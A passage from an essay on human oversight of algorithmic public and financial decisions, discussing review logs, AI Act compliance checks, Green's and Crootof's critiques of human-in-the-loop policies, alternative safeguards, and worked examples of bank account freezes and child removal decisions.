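| Version of the system and the warnings shown with it | Whether the fault was already known |
| Documents opened, and when | Whether she looked at the evidence |
| First answer, final answer and evidence named | Whether the proposal changed her mind |
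| Whether the payment could still continue at that moment | Whether an override would have worked |

The software has to save these details when the caseworker decides, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them six months later. If a claimant uploads a payslip the day after the decision, an investigator who later finds it in the file could wrongly conclude that the caseworker ignored it. The log can't prove that she read a document she opened. It is also a close record of employees' work, so the office should decide in advance who may see it and for how long.

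### What an inspector could ask for

An authority could check compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act using a checklist that covers, for example, whether reviewers have been told about automation bias, whether they have had training, and whether there is a stop button. Langer and colleagues' 2025 paper contrasts such checklists with tests of whether reviewers detect and correct errors. A checklist is cheap, but an office could satisfy every item with reviewers who approve everything. Tests give direct evidence, but they require expertise and money, and the results may not apply to another workplace.

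The paper suggests combining the checklist with seeded tests, for example by testing only where the checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but it would miss an office that has perfect paperwork and only token review. The UK regulator's findings on token review in recruitment show that this is a real danger. When a decision can take away someone's home or job, even a small seeded test seems worth running after the checklist finds no problems.

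Langer and colleagues also warn that, in hindsight, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement as the best possible one. It should therefore set the pass mark before the test. The bank's officers, for example, have to catch more than 57% of the errors for their review to help. If they catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the bank might declare success even though the interval of 50% to 69% includes rates at which the review does more harm than good. If the bank has decided beforehand that the whole interval must lie above 57%, it has to improve the review or run a larger test. It should repeat the test when the provider updates the system or many new officers join, since the old hit rate may no longer apply.

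## Deciding whether to require a human at all

If the bank's officers fail their test, the bank can improve the review and test it again, or it can ask whether a reviewer is the right safeguard. Lawmakers often skip that question. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that Michigan agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding after a lawsuit over MiDAS, a state system that had wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud. But almost half of the earlier findings that involved staff had also been wrong.

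### What 41 policies ask of people

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that governments should stop relying on such policies. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world and sorted them by what they require.

| Requirement | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Token involvement is enough to avoid them, and a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes systems |
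| Human discretion to depart from the output | 14 | People tend to override the wrong outputs |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | None of the documents defines it, and its usual ingredients don't reliably improve decisions |

Ten of the 14 documents on discretion concern American risk scores in criminal justice and child protection. Green included these scores because they were controversial, so the counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide.

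His main claim is that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. London police officers judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as the matches actually were. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, so more people stayed in jail. Human involvement is usually considered "meaningful" if people have the authority to disagree with the system, understand it, and consider all the relevant information. But judges already have that authority, explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and a risk score leads people to give risk more weight without noticing.

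"Cannot" is too strong, since Green himself mentions the Allegheny staff who caught many wrong scores. The later meta-analysis gives his doubts some support, but most of its participants had no information that the AI lacked. He also uses "human oversight" to mean only judgment at the moment an algorithm produces an output, so his argument doesn't cover people who watch for faults over many cases. The evidence does justify his more modest position that an agency should assume a proposed review is ineffective until somebody has shown otherwise.

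### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Green also claims that an ineffective reviewer is worse than none, because her presence persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, at sentencing. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory. If a score may never change a sentence, judges have no reason to look at it, and if it may, the doubts about its quality remain. The court could answer that a score may affect the outcome in some cases without deciding any by itself, but it would then be relying on judges to notice when the score is wrong.

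The reviewer may also take the blame for the system's errors. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a face recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" work and disciplined two officers, though he himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but the chief and the companies had chosen to introduce the system. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that a policy requiring human oversight can guarantee that there is someone to blame.

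Green goes further, arguing that even a reviewer who caught every error would do harm, because agency leaders could cite her review to defend the system whenever anyone questioned it. This argument seems wrong for a benefits system whose only fault is that it makes mistakes, but it is more convincing for mass surveillance, where an accurate system may do more harm than an inaccurate one.

### Making the agency prove its case

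Green proposes replacing human oversight as the main safeguard with "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm for a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to write a report justifying the plan. The agency would first have to show that the use does not cross a "red line", such as face recognition by the police, which Green would ban. It would then have to consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake.

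If the decision follows fixed rules and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm can make most decisions alone, and too much human involvement could make them worse. If the decision needs discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, only people should decide. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows it improves their decisions. The research would start with cheap experiments on lay people and continue with the agency's own staff. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the system, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

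The agency then has to publish the report and obtain approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need a public meeting and then the council's approval for surveillance technology. American federal agencies could adapt the procedure they use for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal and respond to comments.

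For the benefits office, this would mean running its seeded test before the system stopped any payments. The weakness is that the agency has to justify using the algorithm but doesn't have to show that its staff decide well unaided, although people in the meta-analysis did better on average with AI than without it. Public approval also suits some questions better than others. A council can decide whether it wants face recognition, but it is less able to judge whether a hit rate of 60% is good enough, and families under investigation are unlikely to have much influence over the council.

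### Nine reasons for having a person there

Crootof and colleagues think that policymakers often go wrong earlier, by failing to decide what the person is for. They call one common error the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they expect that combining a consistent but rigid computer with a flexible but slow person will produce a system that is consistent and flexible. The system may instead be slow and rigid, because each part changes how the other works.

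The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain shows how giving people more control can make a system less safe. The captain distrusted the ship's new navigation system, which had been prone to errors, so he used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer control of the steering without realising it. During one such mix-up, the ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, and ten sailors died.

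Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop may fill, and an organisation could check each in a different way.

| Role | What the person is there to do | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fix errors and bias, and allow for unusual circumstances | Hit rate and false override rate, by group |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Drills |
| Justification | Give reasons that the decision subject can challenge | Whether the reasons match how the decision was made |
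| Dignity | Treat the decision subject as more than a set of data | Whether she could speak to somebody who listened |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Whether the reviewer had the power, information and time to decide |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | None, since being present is enough |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Length of the delay |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job | Number of jobs |
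| Interface | Help people use the system | Whether users get what they need |

A low hit rate shows only that a reviewer is failing at correction. She may still explain decisions well or stop the system in an emergency. The roles can also conflict, because a caseworker who takes an hour to hear each claimant can't also check 45 cases a day. Crootof and colleagues want legislators to choose a role first and then regulate the whole arrangement, including the software, the training and the working conditions. They criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act because it required the organisation using a system to do little about oversight except follow the instructions. Article 26(2) of the final Act partly addresses that criticism.

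### What people may be owed whatever the accuracy

Some writers think that a person facing a serious decision is owed a human decision-maker even if a computer would make fewer mistakes. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of this argument. In the strong version, letting a computer decide reduces the person to their data, and a human presence is respectful in itself. In the weaker version, the human decision-maker matters because of what they do, such as listening, considering individual circumstances and letting the person object.

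When a clerk signs a refusal in ten seconds, it is hard to see how her signature respects the applicant. *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) argues that people bring empathy to decisions. In its example, a teacher talks to a student who keeps failing and might learn that he has a learning disability, undiagnosed mental health problems, or siblings to look after. The teacher needs empathy to start that conversation, but also the time to have it and the power to extend a deadline.

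A decision can seem fair even if nobody listened to the people it affects. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. A token reviewer could therefore make a decision look fairer without changing it. In the same study, where the data came from affected people's views far more than who made the decision. An office might gain more trust by collecting data specifically for the decision than by having a person sign off on it.

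In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers whether a general right to a human decision could rest on accuracy, on people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, on the quality of the state's reasoning, or on wider effects on society. He concludes that none of these supports such a right, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Green accepts that a general right may be unwise, but thinks that decisions involving ethical judgment and individual context still need a person. Huq's alternative also leaves a practical gap, because a system can be well calibrated across thousands of applicants and still be wrong about the woman with the van, who needs to be able to show a person that the debt isn't hers.

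Accountability is another reason to involve a person. Corrêa and colleagues point out that an AI system cannot be liable because it has no legal personality, whereas the law can hold an overseer responsible. But the bank also has legal personality, so it can be liable whether or not it employs a reviewer. A reviewer should answer for her own carelessness if she had the power, information and time to decide, but her presence shouldn't reduce the bank's liability.

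Removing reviewers also makes it harder to notice when the system is making mistakes. A caseworker who opens payslips may notice within days that it is miscounting four-weekly wages. Without her, the office has to wait for complaints or the next audit. This is a good reason to have people read some ordinary files, though not necessarily all of them, but it works only if they can report problems to someone who will act on them.

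In an article on "institutionalised distrust", Johann Laux suggests a way to keep human reviewers without assuming that they are reliable. He borrows from democratic government, which is designed to limit the damage when officials fail. Reviewers would have to give reasons, serve for limited periods, share important decisions and face outside scrutiny. These checks cost money, and several reviewers who see the same misleading screen may still make the same mistake.

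### What the alternatives can and cannot do

| Safeguard | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before deployment | Keep a system that fails its tests away from the public | Anticipate every later fault or change in workload |
| Automation with audit | Measure errors and find patterns that no single file reveals | Help most people before the decision affects them |
| Right to contest | Give people a hearing and bring in new facts | Reach people who don't know how to complain or are too ill to do so |
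| Liability for the deployer | Give the organisation a financial reason to prevent errors | Undo a loss that money can't repair |
| Simpler rules | Remove some errors at the source and let people check the result | Allow for unusual circumstances |
| Not automating | Avoid the system's own errors | Prevent human error, prejudice or delay |

Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023), in *How AI can Learn from the Law*, propose that humans review algorithmic decisions only on appeal. This concentrates scarce reviewers on disputed cases, where they can hear new information. But it depends on people appealing, which few patients do when an insurer denies a claim.

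Liability can address errors that nobody appeals, but only if the victims sue or an authority acts for them. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, argues that American law makes it hard for victims to recover from the companies behind AI products, partly because contracts limit those companies' liability. It proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, eases the burden of proof for technically complex products. However, the directive mainly covers manufacturers and harm such as injury or property damage, so it would do little for someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank.

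Simpler rules deserve more attention than they get. If the housing benefit office compared a whole year's earnings with twelve times the monthly limit, the dates on which four-weekly wages are paid would hardly matter, and claimants could do the calculation themselves. But the office would react more slowly when someone's income really changed.

### Freezing a bank account

Suppose a bank has a million customers, and thieves try to take money from 100 of their accounts each day. The bank's system freezes 90 of those accounts and 500 that are not under attack, so about 85% of the freezes are wrong. But the system has to act alone, because an instant transfer in the euro area arrives within ten seconds and a person who had to approve each freeze would usually be too late.

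But a person can decide soon afterwards whether the freeze should continue. At six minutes each, reviewing 590 freezes takes 59 hours a day, or about ten employees reviewing for six hours each. If they quickly lift 400 of the 500 wrongful freezes and their time costs €40 an hour, each correction costs about €6. If one affected customer in ten claimed compensation, an average payment of €60 would make the review worth its cost. Liability could therefore give this bank a reason to review freezes even if the law didn't require it to involve a person.

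If the employees also wrongly lift 5% of the 90 justified freezes, four or five customers a day are again exposed to a thief. The employees should therefore call each customer on a number the bank already had, and release only the payments that customer confirms.

A right to contest works better for frozen bank accounts than for denied insurance claims, because most customers notice quickly when their card stops working. The bank needs a telephone line staffed by people who can lift a freeze, and it should let customers buy food while they wait. If the bank suspects the customer herself of money laundering, the law may forbid it to tell her why her account is frozen. She then can't argue her case properly, so an independent auditor has to examine a sample of such freezes. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the bank can argue that it needs full automation because transfers happen so fast, which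 it can't argue for loan refusals. It would still have to offer human intervention.

### Removing a child

Decisions to take a child from his parents are different because they are rare, most allow time for a hearing, and a mistake can do permanent damage. Suppose an investigator visits the eight-year-old boy whose family scored 19, and her office has to decide whether to ask a court to remove him. A rule that removed every child with a score of 19 or more would take him from the aunt who is now looking after him. An audit might find the error a year later, but neither compensation nor an appeal could undo the year of separation.

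Nobody can prove before deployment that software would protect children better than judges do when deciding whether to remove a child from home, because nobody learns how a child would have fared under the other decision. Software that predicts removal learns from judges' past decisions, including their mistakes. People who care only about accuracy and people who think parents are owed a hearing should therefore both conclude for now that software shouldn't make this decision. They would disagree only if a system could be shown to protect children better than judges do.

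Software can still help collect the records, as long as the parents and their lawyer can see and correct them. The judge should hear from the parents and the investigator and then decide for herself, instead of checking a recommendation to remove the boy. If he is in danger tonight, a caseworker may have to act first, but the court should hear the case within days.

Requiring a human here doesn't guarantee a good decision. Judges and caseworkers also overlook evidence and treat families unequally, and did so before they had scores to consult. The parents need a lawyer and a right of appeal, and a second caseworker should examine the evidence without knowing what the first recommended. The county should also have independent experts re-examine a random sample of cases, including those where it left children at home, and compare the results by group.
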